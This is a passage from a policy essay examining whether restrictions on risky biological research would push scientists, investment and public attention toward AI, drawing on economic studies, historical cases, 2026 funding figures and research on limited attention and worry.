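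One standard deviation is a small distance. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. An average next project would be to test a DNA vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus in the same animals, and a project one standard deviation closer would be to test a dengue vaccine in them. The virologist would need the fourfold increase to choose the immunodeficiency virus over dengue. A move to AI is so far outside this range that multiplying the estimate can't show how large an increase it would require.

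The estimated price may be somewhat too high even for small moves. NIH staff often use these competitions to fill gaps in their portfolio, and scientists may have neglected those topics for reasons other than the cost of switching. Congress also influences the choice of topics, and its interest tends to follow scientific opportunity, which would make the estimate too low.

A bigger problem with applying the figure to a ban is that everyone in Myers's data could continue their old work, so he measured how much extra money it takes to draw scientists out of a field that is still open. A scientist whose project has become illegal may switch topics for no extra money. His results are therefore a better guide to where displaced scientists would go than to how many would leave, and they suggest that most would move to very closely related topics.

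The effects of the grants also faded after four to five years, according to Myers (2019) in *Scientist led or mission oriented*. Until then, winners published more than comparable losers and moved closer to the target topic. He estimated that a 30% change of direction, which is common in the data, would require an expected $4 million or so, more than any of the NIH's common grants. He also knew of no grant meant simply to help a laboratory change its focus. A government that wanted displaced biologists to move into safer biology could offer one, which would probably be cheaper than drawing in people from open fields.

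### The pivot penalty

Scientists who do move tend to have less success in the new area. In *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues measured how far each of about 26 million papers departed from its authors' earlier work by comparing the journals it cited with those its authors had cited before. The scale ran from 0 for the same mix of journals to 1 for no overlap. They then checked whether each paper was among the 5% most cited in its field and year.

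Of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4% reached the top group, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it. Patents showed a similar pattern, and the penalty for moving away from earlier work had grown over five decades.

This comparison alone would not prove that moving causes the harm, since people may move because their work is already going badly. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at scientists who had built on someone else's paper before it was retracted. These scientists lost part of the basis for their research through no fault of their own, which makes them a closer match for people under a restriction than most of the sample. They moved further than comparable scientists, and their impact fell. Hill and colleagues also examined Covid-19 research, which strongly attracted scientists from other fields. Papers on the disease generally received many citations,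 but those by scientists from more distant fields did worse than the others.

A virologist who began writing papers on machine learning would be near the far end of the scale, whereas one who moved to immunology would still cite many of the same journals. The penalty should therefore be much larger for a move to AI. Many virologists might move anyway, because citations measure academic success and a company may value a competent programmer who never publishes. But a count of the people who enter AI would overstate what the field gains from them, at least for the first few years.

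The exception is AI work that needs a biologist. AI companies want to know whether their models could help someone make a dangerous virus, and a virologist can judge the models' answers better than most computer scientists. Other virologists could work on models that predict the structure of proteins. A virologist has more to offer in either job than in general AI development, so a shift out of virology may add more to safety testing and AI for biology than to general AI capabilities. This is only a prediction based on how hard it is to change fields, and the number of safety jobs may be small.

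*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that even students, who have little expertise to lose, are at a disadvantage when they apply to doctoral programmes in a new discipline. A recommendation from someone who publishes in that discipline seems to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage. Those admitted after changing discipline were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional research.

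### American mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

Borjas and Doran studied a shock that led researchers to change fields. After the Soviet Union collapsed, over 1,000 mathematicians left, and about a third of them settled in the United States. The newcomers were concentrated in certain fields. Differential equations, for example, accounted for almost 18% of Soviet papers in the late 1980s but only about 5% of American ones. Some American mathematicians therefore faced many new competitors, while others faced few.

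The data cover 711,497 papers published by 78,684 American mathematicians between 1940 and 2009. Borjas and Doran classed the ten fields with the most Soviet papers as Soviet-style. They compared, before and after 1992, Americans whose first paper was in one of those ten fields with Americans whose first paper was in another field.

Mathematicians who had started in Soviet-style fields used to write 30–35% of their later papers in other fields, and this share rose to about 50% by 2005. Those who had started elsewhere continued to write about 20% of their papers in Soviet-style fields; if anything, that share fell slightly. After adjusting for experience and for fixed differences between individuals, Borjas and Doran estimate that the chance of moving out of the Soviet-style fields rose by about 12 percentage points relative to the chance of moving in.

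Some of this shift would have happened without the newcomers. Mathematicians in other countries also moved away from the same fields, by 9.4 points, and the Americans moved 3.1 points further. Other countries had received Soviet mathematicians too, though fewer relative to their size. Weighted by earlier output, the influx added 3.4% to the supply of mathematicians in the United States and 2.0% elsewhere. If the extra 1.4% explains the extra 3.1 points, the full American influx explains about 7.5 points, or about three-fifths of the American shift. The rest would reflect a worldwide change in what mathematicians found interesting. This calculation assumes that the worldwide change affected Americans and others equally, but it is a rare attempt to measure the two causes separately.

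Before 1992, mathematicians from Soviet-style fields took an average of 2.3 years to produce their first paper outside those fields. Afterwards they took 5.1 years. Many people may have been trying to enter the same areas at once, and similar crowding could push displaced virologists into more distant fields. But the delay may also have come before the decision to move, if mathematicians who were struggling to publish then decided to try something new. Borjas and Doran say their data cannot separate these explanations.

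The most productive mathematicians, roughly the top 1% by number of papers, hardly moved, with an estimated effect close to zero. On one measure, tenured mathematicians also moved less than others. Borjas and Doran think the best mathematicians gained enough from the newcomers' ideas to make up for the competition. A ban on a biological technique would bring no such benefit, so leading biologists might be less inclined to stay in their field, although they would also find it easiest to get permission or private money.

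New American mathematicians also became less likely to start in Soviet-style fields. The share whose first paper was in one of these fields fell from 32.7% in 1989 to about 22% in 2007. After 1992, it fell by 5.5 percentage points more than in the rest of the world. A restriction on virology could similarly keep students from entering the field, and a survey of former virologists would miss them.

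All these moves were within mathematics. The mathematicians needed no new equipment, few of them relied on grants, and most could keep the same job in the same department. No one forbade them to continue their earlier work. If crowding alone moved people between topics, a ban should move more of them, but the data contain no evidence that they would leave for a different discipline.

### Physicists in biology and on Wall Street

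Some physicists moved to a much more distant field, biology, around the time of the Second World War. Francis Crick had designed naval mines, and Maurice Wilkins had worked on separating uranium for the atomic bomb, before they made the move. They later shared a Nobel Prize for work on the structure of DNA. Leo Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction, took up biology in the late 1940s. The usual explanation is that the bomb had put such physicists off their field and that they found an alternative in Erwin Schrödinger's book *What Is Life?* (1944).

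Disgust with weapons may have pushed some physicists into biology, but physics had not been restricted, and it grew rapidly after the war with military money. Biology had also attracted physicists before the bomb. Max Delbrück, whose research on viruses that infect bacteria drew in several other physicists, moved to biology in the 1930s. The Rockefeller Foundation was already paying for the use of physical methods in biology, and Britain's Medical Research Council later supported both Crick and Wilkins.

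The war also made it easier for Crick to leave physics. It had interrupted his doctorate, and a bomb had destroyed his apparatus, so at 31 he had little specialised work to abandon. He later considered this an advantage, because most scientists of his age were trapped by what they already knew.

Most of the evidence comes from famous careers, which people remember because they went well. For each physicist who succeeded in biology as Crick did, several others may have tried it and achieved little, as the pivot penalty would suggest. These cases show that a few talented people can transform a field far from their own, but we cannot estimate from them how many people would move after a ban.

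The cancellation of the Superconducting Super Collider is closer to a restriction. Congress stopped this giant particle accelerator in Texas in October 1993, mainly because of its rising cost, after the government had spent about $2 billion on it. Some 2,000 people worked at its laboratory. According to a popular story, the physicists became "quants" on Wall Street, using mathematics to price and trade financial products.

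Some of the laboratory's scientists certainly moved to finance, but the published accounts rely mostly on individual careers, and none appears to compare these scientists with similar physicists elsewhere. Wall Street had been hiring physicists since the 1980s. Emanuel Derman, one of the best known, joined Goldman Sachs in 1985. The end of the Cold War had also weakened the job market for physicists before the cancellation. Some of the laboratory's staff would therefore have moved to finance even without the cancellation, but nobody knows how many.

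Physicists could still work in particle physics. Fermilab, near Chicago, still had a powerful accelerator, and its researchers announced the discovery of the top quark in 1995. European governments approved the Large Hadron Collider in December 1994, and the United States agreed three years later to help build it. Many American physicists ended up doing the research in Switzerland that they had hoped to do in Texas.

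The story still matters for AI because finance paid well for general mathematical ability, as AI companies do now. A physicist could price options without knowing much about finance beforehand. A computational biologist is similarly placed to move into AI, unlike a virologist who has spent twenty years at the laboratory bench.

### Biomedical researchers since 2025

The American cuts to biomedical research are the obvious place to look for researchers moving into AI. Liu and colleagues reported in *JAMA* that the NIH terminated 694 grants, worth $1.8 billion, between 28 February and 8 April 2025 alone. AI companies were hiring heavily at the time, so researchers had strong reasons both to leave biomedicine and to move into AI.

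No published study appears to have counted how many of the affected researchers entered AI. The figures that drew most attention concern moves to other countries, not other fields. In a March 2025 *Nature* poll, about three-quarters of more than 1,600 scientists said they were considering leaving the United States. The respondents were self-selected, so they may have been unusually worried, and many people who consider leaving never do. Taking the same research to Europe would also count as leakage, not displacement.

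Earlier interruptions in funding offer better evidence. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024), Tham, Staudt and colleagues linked university payments to tax and census records for people in laboratories that depended on a single major NIH grant. When the grant lapsed for more than 30 days, staff were three percentage points, or 40%, more likely to be later not working in the United States. About half of these people seemed to have left the country for good. Those who still worked in the United States earned 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued.

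Lower earnings are hard to reconcile with a large move into well-paid technology jobs. But the lapses took place before the current AI boom, and a short gap in a grant is much milder than a ban. The study does show that the question is answerable for 2025, since the same kinds of records would identify who hired the people who left.

The investigators would need a list of everyone paid from a cancelled grant, including students and technicians, and their jobs over at least the next three years. They would need to know what each person worked on as well as the employer's name, because a biologist at an AI company could be working on capabilities or on safety. They would also need data on graduate school applications, to find the students who chose computer science after biology departments cut places.

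The hardest part of measuring whether funding cuts push researchers into AI is estimating how many would have gone there anyway. The government unintentionally made this easier when it froze money for whole universities, including Columbia and Harvard, over disputes that had little to do with any particular science. Immunologists at those universities lost grants while immunologists elsewhere kept theirs. If the two groups were alike beforehand, and 5% of the first and 3% of the second had entered AI by 2028, the cuts would have moved about 2% of the first group into AI. Both universities later recovered much of the money, so the same comparison could also show how many researchers had waited for funding to return.

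## Whether investment changes fields

Money is easier to move between fields than people, who have to retrain. An investor who would have bought shares in a vaccine company can buy shares in an AI company the same day. Whether a restriction causes such a move depends on who controls the money and what else they could do with it.

### Directed technical change

Economists use the term directed technical change for the idea that companies direct their research to where they expect the highest profit. A ban lowers the expected profit from the forbidden research, which makes every permitted project more attractive by comparison but doesn't necessarily bring those projects more money.

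Suppose a drug company has four possible projects, each costing $100 million. It expects yearly returns of 20% from research on a virus, 15% from a cancer drug, 12% from a diagnostic test and 8% from an AI program, and its investors want at least 10%. If the company can raise as much as it likes, it funds the first three. If a government then bans the virus project, the company keeps funding the drug and the test, and its research budget falls from $300 million to $200 million. It still doesn't fund the AI program, because the expected return is still below 10%.

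Now suppose the company can raise only $200 million. Before the ban, it funds the virus project and the cancer drug. Afterwards, it funds the cancer drug and the diagnostic test, so the ban has moved $100 million into diagnostics. A ban therefore redirects a company's money mainly when the company has more good projects than it can fund.

A ban can also raise the return on a permitted project. If customers still want to know how the virus behaves, they may pay more for the AI program, raising its return from 8% to 11%. Even a company with unlimited funds would then develop it. The nuclear test moratorium had this effect on supercomputing, because the weapons laboratories still needed the information they used to get from tests.

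When a company's research budget shrinks, the spare money goes back to its investors. They may put it into AI, but they may also buy property or government bonds, so probably only part of the money will fund research of any kind.

Public research money moves between fields less easily, because legislatures approve it for particular purposes. If the NIH stops funding one kind of virus experiment, it can pay for other biology but cannot invest in a chatbot company. Congress could cut the agency's budget instead, but the savings would go to the Treasury, and there is no particular reason they would then go to AI.

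Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, are freer to change fields. But many specialise, and someone who has spent a career judging drug trials has little advantage in choosing AI companies. The pension funds and university endowments that supply their money can move more easily by backing an AI fund the next time they invest.

### Where the money for energy research came from

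Climate economists have studied a similar question, whether new energy research replaces other research, and have reached opposite answers in their models. William Nordhaus assumed a fixed supply of researchers, so everyone who joins an energy project leaves another one. Buonanno and colleagues treated energy research and other research as complements that grow together. If Nordhaus's assumption held for biology, every virologist and dollar that a ban freed would go to other research, but if the fields were complements, the ban would shrink other research too.

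Popp and Newell (2009), in *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?*, tested this with American data. They first measured how research spending in each industry changed when companies across the economy spent more on energy research. Their main sample covered 16 industries from 1983 to 1997. In the 11 that devoted less than 5% of their research to energy, such as food and textiles, an extra dollar of energy research changed an average industry's research spending by about a tenth of a cent. They concluded that energy research had not drawn money from unrelated sectors.

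That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the estimate for each industry has a margin of error of about 11 cents either way. A loss of nine cents in each of the 11 industries would add up to almost the whole dollar. The data show no sign of displacement across sectors but cannot rule it out.

Popp and Newell found more displacement inside companies. Using patents as a measure of research, they followed 31 companies that worked on alternative energy, such as solar power, fuel cells and liquid fuel from coal. Each additional energy patent came with roughly one fewer patent of other kinds. The result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis, and some of the variables they used to separate cause from coincidence were weak. They found no clear displacement at 13 companies working on more efficient cars. These companies were larger and probably less short of money,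 which would fit the example of the drug company, but there were also fewer of them to study.

Alternative energy research replaced closely related research. At 12 oil refiners, the share of patents in alternative energy tended to rise when the share in refining fell, with a correlation of −0.70. Some negative correlation is expected between shares of a total, but the correlation with pollution control was only −0.39. Popp and Newell considered this shift good for the environment because refining patents help to produce more fossil fuel.

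This evidence comes from energy research, which was expanding, so it applies to a ban only by analogy. If growth in energy research draws little investment away from food companies, a decline in virology probably sends little to AI. The analogy is imperfect because a company can borrow to enter a growing field, whereas a ban leaves it with cash and staff to use elsewhere.

Popp and Newell also cite a survey about a case closer to a restriction. After Austria set new limits on volatile organic compounds (the fumes given off by many paints and solvents), most of the companies surveyed cancelled or postponed other research to do more environmental research. The limits drew money towards the restricted activity because, unlike a total ban, they let companies keep their products if they found a cleaner way to make them.

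### Radiation overdoses and safer scanners

Fear of a technology can change how profitable it is, even without a new rule. In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal radiation dose during CT scans, which combine X-rays from many angles into a detailed image. The *New York Times* then published more than 20 articles on the risks of medical radiation. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) examines whether the alarm changed what manufacturers invented.

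They sorted American patents on X-ray and CT equipment into 140 narrow categories. Eight concerned radiation protection, dose control or fault detection, and the other 132 concerned features such as image quality. They then compared the two groups before and after 2010, as the stem cell studies compared restricted and unrestricted fields.

Galasso and Luo estimate that each safety category had about 1.8 more patents a year after 2010 than the 1.6 or so it would have had without the alarm, a rise of roughly 110%. Patents in the other categories held steady, so manufacturers do not seem to have cut other work to do the safety work. When Galasso and Luo compared the safety categories with more distant technologies, such as artificial joints, the increase was usually between 56% and 87%. It was 36% when they also left out every company that patented in both fields.

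Manufacturers' applications to the FDA for new radiation scanners also rose by about 30% relative to other medical devices, although this estimate is less certain. The alarm led doctors to order fewer high-radiation scans after 2010, but it also increased demand for safer scanners, and hospitals became more likely to replace their CT machines.

Some money probably also went to substitutes, since patents on MRI and ultrasound, which use no ionizing radiation, rose by about 10%. Galasso and Luo think improving CT was more profitable than replacing it. The alarm therefore produced mainly safety technology within the same industry, which is what supporters of differential development would want from a restriction.

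The absolute increase was small. An extra 1.8 patents a year in each of eight categories makes about 14 a year, in a field that was producing nearly 400 other patents annually. The alarm greatly increased safety patenting, but it remained a small share of the field's patents.

Investment does not always stay in the industry. In Galasso and Luo's model, total innovation tends to grow when existing products are much less safe than science allows, because companies have many improvements to sell. If products are already nearly as safe as possible, the loss of riskier projects outweighs the gain, and total research falls. A ban on making a virus more transmissible might fit the second case, since transmissibility is both the danger and the subject of the research.

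An earlier study by the same two economists shows how investment can shrink. When American suppliers of polymers, the plastics used in medical implants, faced a much greater risk of lawsuits, they restricted their sales to implant makers, and innovation in implants fell sharply. The suppliers had other customers, so they did not need to make implants safer to stay in business.

### Biotechnology and AI since 2025

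Investors are still funding biotechnology, although AI now takes most of the world's venture capital. Companies developing medicines raised $30.5 billion in 2025, and the bank J.P. Morgan expects them to raise about $33 billion in 2026 (Masson 2026, *US biotechs take lion’s share of $54.5B VC money raised since 2025*). The first half of 2026 was the strongest since the start of 2022 (Wu 2026, *Biotech startup funding gap widens despite rebound in VC investment*). Biotechnology has also recovered on the stock market, where new listings raised $7.5 billion in the first three quarters of 2026 (Masson, *Biotech IPOs raise $7.5B as sector’s performance rally flattens*).

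Venture investment grew in both AI and other fields in the first nine months of 2026, but much faster in AI. According to figures from the research company CB Insights, published by the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ in *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), AI investment reached $495.5 billion, 2.8 times as much as a year earlier. Total venture investment doubled to $698.3 billion. AI's share rose from about half to 71%, while investment in everything else grew from roughly $170 billion to $203 billion.

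Data from Crunchbase, another research company, put AI's share of venture funding in the third quarter at almost two thirds (International Business Times, *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding*, 2026), while the CB Insights figures imply 55%. In the United States, AI took 82.7% of the value of venture deals in the first three quarters (Dominguez, *Global VC Hits $698B Through Q3*, 2026). A few companies account for much of the increase. OpenAI and Anthropic alone raised $227 billion in nine months, almost seven times what J.P. Morgan expects all medicine companies to raise in the year.

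Biotechnology, especially its youngest companies, might still have grown faster without competition from AI. BioSpace's *Alphabet’s GV is one of biotech’s most influential corporate investors* (2026) reports about 170 early financing rounds in biotechnology, compared with a peak of 400 in 2021. Investors currently prefer companies whose drugs have passed some trials, which could be due to the lure of AI or to caution after earlier losses.

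Regulation explains little of this pattern. The American restrictions of 2025 and 2026 on dangerous virus experiments mainly affect government-funded research, which venture investors seldom pay for, and biotechnology investment rose after the first restrictions. Even deaths in clinical trials have not driven investors away from cell therapy, which treats patients with living cells. BioSpace's *Cell therapy investment grows as safety events rankle Big Pharma's CAR T* reported that cell and gene therapy companies raised $2.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, much of it from one large deal with Johnson & Johnson.

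Investors have left some parts of biology even though no ban forced them out. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) says that many sources of private capital are now closed to new synthetic biology companies because investors lost billions of dollars on earlier ones. If a government restricted synthetic biology now, a later fall in investment could easily be mistaken for an effect of the restriction.

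Interest rates are a better explanation for the slump in biotechnology after 2021. The US central bank raised its main rate from near zero in early 2022 to more than 5% in 2023, and higher rates reduce the present value of distant profits. If investors raise the return they require from 8% to 12% a year, a dollar of profit expected in 12 years, a plausible wait for a new drug, loses 35% of its value, falling from about 40 cents to 26 cents, while a dollar expected in three years loses only 10%.

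But interest rates affect AI companies too, so they can hardly explain why investment in AI nearly tripled in a year while investment in biotechnology rose only modestly. They also don't explain why British biotechnology companies raised more in the third quarter of 2026 even though venture investment in Britain fell overall (Barrie, 2026, *UK biotech poised for record VC year after maintaining recovery momentum*). Companies in the same country face the same interest rates, so investors must have had other reasons to favour biotechnology.

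AI's own prospects best explain its growth. Customers are paying for it, and third-quarter revenue at Amazon's cloud business, which rents out computing power, rose 39% from a year earlier to $46 billion (Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*). Some investors may also be buying because others are. Customer demand and imitation can both draw investment to AI without a restriction in another field.

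Investment in AI also brings money into biology. Isomorphic Labs, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet that uses AI to design drugs, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. OpenAI helped fund a $400 million round for Chai Discovery, which designs antibodies with AI (BioSpace's *5 biggest venture capital raises of Q3 2026* (2026)). Such companies can appear in the totals for both fields, so money counted as AI investment has not always been diverted from biotechnology.

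Economists could test the effect of regulation more directly with venture databases, which usually list the investors in each round. If a government restricted one branch of biotechnology, an economist could compare what that branch's previous investors invested in next with what investors in an unrestricted branch did. If only the first group increased its investment in AI, that would be good evidence of displacement.

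### The scale of AI spending

Suppose every dollar released by a restriction went to AI. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Most of this pays for chips and data centres, though some is unrelated to AI. The following table compares the midpoint, $730 billion, with sums that a restriction might release. The first row assumes that each project in the gain-of-function pause cost $1 million a year.

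| Money that might move | Amount | Share of $730 billion | Time the four companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 projects in the gain-of-function pause of 2014 | $20 million | 0.003% | 14 minutes |
| NIH funding for fetal tissue research in 2024 | $53 million | 0.007% | 38 minutes |
| 694 NIH grants terminated in early 2025 | $1.8 billion | 0.25% | 22 hours |
| All venture investment in medicines in 2026 (projected) | $33 billion | 4.5% | 17 days |

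The figure in the third row is far too high as an estimate of the money a ban would free up. The NIH terminated those grants for many reasons besides safety, and their value covers several years of work. Even so, $1.8 billion is small compared with ordinary changes in the companies' plans. Between July and October 2026, Microsoft alone reduced its forecast by $5 billion.

The four companies' spending in the third quarter was 84% higher than a year earlier. At that rate, it grows by 0.25% about every day and a half. If all $1.8 billion went to AI in a single year, it would bring the growth of AI spending forward by about a day and a half. Diverting all venture investment in medicines to AI, which no realistic ban would do, would bring that growth forward by less than a month.

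The companies also may not be able to use more money immediately. Microsoft reduced its forecast because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late. When construction and chips limit a company's growth, more money may raise the price of equipment more than it increases the supply. In that case, the company is like the drug maker that can already raise as much money as it wants.

The companies have also paid for most of this investment themselves, so they have not depended on investors leaving biotechnology. In the first nine months of 2026, they spent $496.7 billion and took in $498 billion in cash from their operations, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026).

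This may change as they borrow more. Together with the software company Oracle, they issued $218 billion of bonds in the same nine months, and Bank of America estimates that capital spending by the largest data centre operators could reach $1,163 billion in 2027 (LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026)). Heavy borrowing could make capital more expensive for other industries, including biotechnology, and so could draw money from biology to AI even if no one had restricted biology.

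Capital spending is a poor measure of the parts of AI that need little capital. For $20 million, a developer could pay for more than three training runs like DeepSeek's final one for V3, though not the research behind them. A few million dollars could also support a whole university group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, which could be a substantial addition to such a small field.

A small diversion of investment is most likely to matter in AI tools for biology, because biology agencies can pay for them within their remit. The Stanford review describes Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences that can generate complete virus genomes, some of which worked when scientists built them. A virologist who loses permission for a laboratory experiment could apply for a grant to improve such a model. The agency would still record the grant as biological research, although the money would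 be advancing AI.

Whether this made people safer would depend on what the model was for, since a model that designs more transmissible viruses would preserve the danger the ban was meant to remove. The review also notes that scientists have limited capacity to test what these models produce, so a ban that also closed laboratories might slow the models' development.

Small public sums can also attract much larger private ones. In the 1990s, government funding for sequencing the human genome created demand for faster machines, and private investors soon put money into them. Public money has more influence when an industry has few other customers, as supercomputer makers did in the 1990s. A biology agency that began buying ordinary AI chips today would have far less influence.

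Money moving from AI into biology could have a much larger effect. The Stanford review estimates that turning biology into a general method of manufacturing, one that could grow products as different as computers and explosives, might take $100 billion of basic research over 20 years. That is $5 billion a year, or about 0.7% of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026. A restriction on AI that diverted even 1% of their spending into biology could therefore transform the field and speed up dangerous research as well as vaccines.

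## Whether public and regulatory scrutiny changes fields

Scrutiny can grow in one field without shrinking in another, because a campaigner who has learned to distrust one technology can also distrust a second. An engineer, by contrast, has to leave the laboratory to join an AI company. Scrutiny still uses limited resources, such as front-page space, campaign budgets and legislative committee time.

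If attention is scarce, settling the argument over biotechnology should free some of it for AI. How much AI would gain depends on the other subjects competing for attention. Suppose a committee holds 40 hearings a year, eight on biology and four on AI. A ban settles the biological questions, and the committee divides the eight freed hearings among its other subjects in proportion to the number each already has. AI gains one hearing. If AI already had 16, it would gain four. While the ban is still in dispute, though, biology takes up more hearings than usual and AI probably gets fewer.

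Scrutiny can also spread from one field to another. A ban on dangerous biology experiments gives legislators a legal definition of unacceptable risk and a licensing scheme to copy, and it leaves experienced campaigners looking for another cause. AI is then likely to attract more scrutiny while people are still arguing about biology. But if most people come to regard the ban as a mistake, it becomes an argument for leaving AI alone.

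Scrutiny of AI can increase after a biological ban either because attention is scarce and moves to AI or because concern spreads from biology to AI, so an increase then wouldn't show which explanation is right. Scrutiny of AI during the dispute over the ban would be more informative, because it should fall if attention is scarce and rise if concern spreads.

### Competition for attention

The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in *Up and down with ecology* (1972). A problem that experts already know about suddenly alarms the public, which at first expects a quick solution. People then realise what a solution would require and lose interest, and a newer problem takes its place. On this account, attention to a problem can fade while the problem is still largely unsolved. Attention may therefore leave biotechnology even if the field is not restricted, and a restriction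 may come too late to free much attention for other fields.

Downs also expected the agencies and programmes founded at the height of concern to outlast it. Hogwood (1985) compared opinion polls with the history of US federal organisations and found that governments create and reorganise the most agencies during the peak of public concern or just after it. A field that loses public attention before it has a regulator could therefore end up without one. This risk is greater for AI than for biology, which already has permanent agencies to supervise drugs, laboratories and pathogens.

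In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk described newspapers, legislatures, courts and campaign groups as separate arenas, each with room for only a limited number of problems at once. Problems compete to enter an arena and need new drama to stay there. But the arenas are linked, so a problem that gains attention in one tends to gain it in the others. Their theory therefore allows scrutiny to spread, even though it is built on scarcity.

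Stories about activists changing causes are common but hard to trust. In 1970, the *Harvard Crimson* observed that newspapers were telling students that the environment had replaced Vietnam as the fashionable cause. The *New York Times* had predicted that ecology would replace the war as the main student issue. The first Earth Day, that April, drew enormous crowds, but about a week later President Nixon announced the invasion of Cambodia, and students at hundreds of colleges went on strike against the war.

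Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, tested the idea of competition more formally, by treating attention as a zero-sum game in which one issue gains only what others lose. In simplified form, his model is

Δ*P* = *bMQ* − *cNP*.

Here *P* is the share of the public that considers an issue the country's most important problem, and *Q* is the share that names a rival issue. *M* and *N* are the amounts of news about the issue and its rival in the previous week. News about an issue can draw only people who are worried about something else, so *M* multiplies *Q*. The second term represents the people who switch back to the rival.

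Zhu applied the model to the US budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession over 48 weeks in 1990 and 1991. He counted stories on the front page of the *New York Times* and the evening news of three television networks, and used 16 national polls to measure public concern. As he expected, news about either the deficit or the war reduced concern about the other, especially when part of the federal government shut down in October 1990 and when war approached. But news about either one increased concern about the recession, probably because reporters kept mentioning the damage to the economy.

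Zhu concluded that competition was the norm because four of the six relationships went in the predicted direction, but two of those four were too weak to distinguish from zero. The polls asked for the most important problem, so a person who began to name the war had to stop naming the deficit, however worried they still were about it. Zhu had to estimate most of the weekly opinion figures by drawing straight lines between polls. He acknowledged that the three issues accounted for only 40% of answers, and that averages for the whole public might hide what individuals were doing.

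The recession is the most relevant part of the test here because it illustrates how an issue can gain attention from news about another when reporters connect the two. Zhu also mentions a study in which AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases either did not compete for coverage or reinforced one another's coverage. AI and biotechnology are likely to compete for attention when the news treats them as separate topics, but much less likely to when a story about engineered viruses also mentions the software that helped design them.

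### Worry during the pandemic

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. Covid-19 gave researchers an unusually good chance to test this, because it appeared suddenly and was unrelated to most of what people already worried about.

Attention to climate change fell during the COVID-19 pandemic. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, examined every link that Americans shared on Facebook between August 2019 and December 2020. Sharing of climate content dropped by 80% as the virus spread in spring 2020, recovered briefly during that autumn's record wildfires and then fell again. Attention seems to have come back in the longer run. *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media* (2026) cites other research that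 found a recovery towards its pre-pandemic level.

Concern about climate change fell much less, if at all. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Three of their four measures of how serious people thought climate change was did not change significantly, and the fourth fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and caused by people. After three months of lockdown, 55% thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than Covid-19, while 33% thought the reverse.

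Over much the same period, the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%, even though people's opinions had barely moved. Scarce attention may not explain the whole drop, because lockdown also stopped the marches and school strikes that people had been tweeting about. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a permanent worry for many people in Britain. If so, a newer concern such as AI might be easier to displace.

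Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020), in *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention*, found the same split in six cities in the United States, Italy and China. They combined about 20,000 survey responses with 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As Covid-19 cases rose, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but worry about both increased. Attention to unemployment and the economy rose along with attention to the virus, much as news of the war had raised attention to the recession in Zhu's data. The published version, *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), is more cautious. It claims only that there may be a finite pool of attention and that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

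Oleg Smirnov, a political scientist at Stony Brook University, and his team disagree. WRVO's *Study finds COVID-19 distracted people, forcing climate change to the back burner* (2022) described their analysis of climate tweets. As cases and deaths rose, the tweets became less negative and expressed less fear and anger, according to the abstract that Marginal Revolution quoted. The team took this as support for a finite pool of worry. Tweets are weaker evidence on this point than repeated surveys, because the calmer tone could have come from a change in who was still tweeting about the climate. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19*, a later study of nearly 24 million tweets, acknowledges that surveys tend to support limited attention over limited worry.

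If Covid-19 cut attention to the climate by half or more for some months, a dispute over virology rules, which would be tiny by comparison, should take much less attention from AI. People already worried about AI would probably stay worried, though they and their representatives might hear less about it.

### Warnings of catastrophe and AI's present harms

People who study AI also disagree about limited attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the view that talk of hypothetical catastrophes draws attention and resources away from harm that AI already does. Some critics add that technology companies benefit from such talk because they can present themselves as careful while escaping pressure over their current products. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how public bodies assess risk, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking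 about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives draw attention away from present harms in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants in the first experiment then rated what AI could do. Those in the second rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter, and those in the third rated all three.

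Warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe raised participants' ratings of its ability to do so by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If anything, the warnings increased concern about immediate harm too. They raised ratings of AI's ability to cause it by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the smaller increase could be due to chance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

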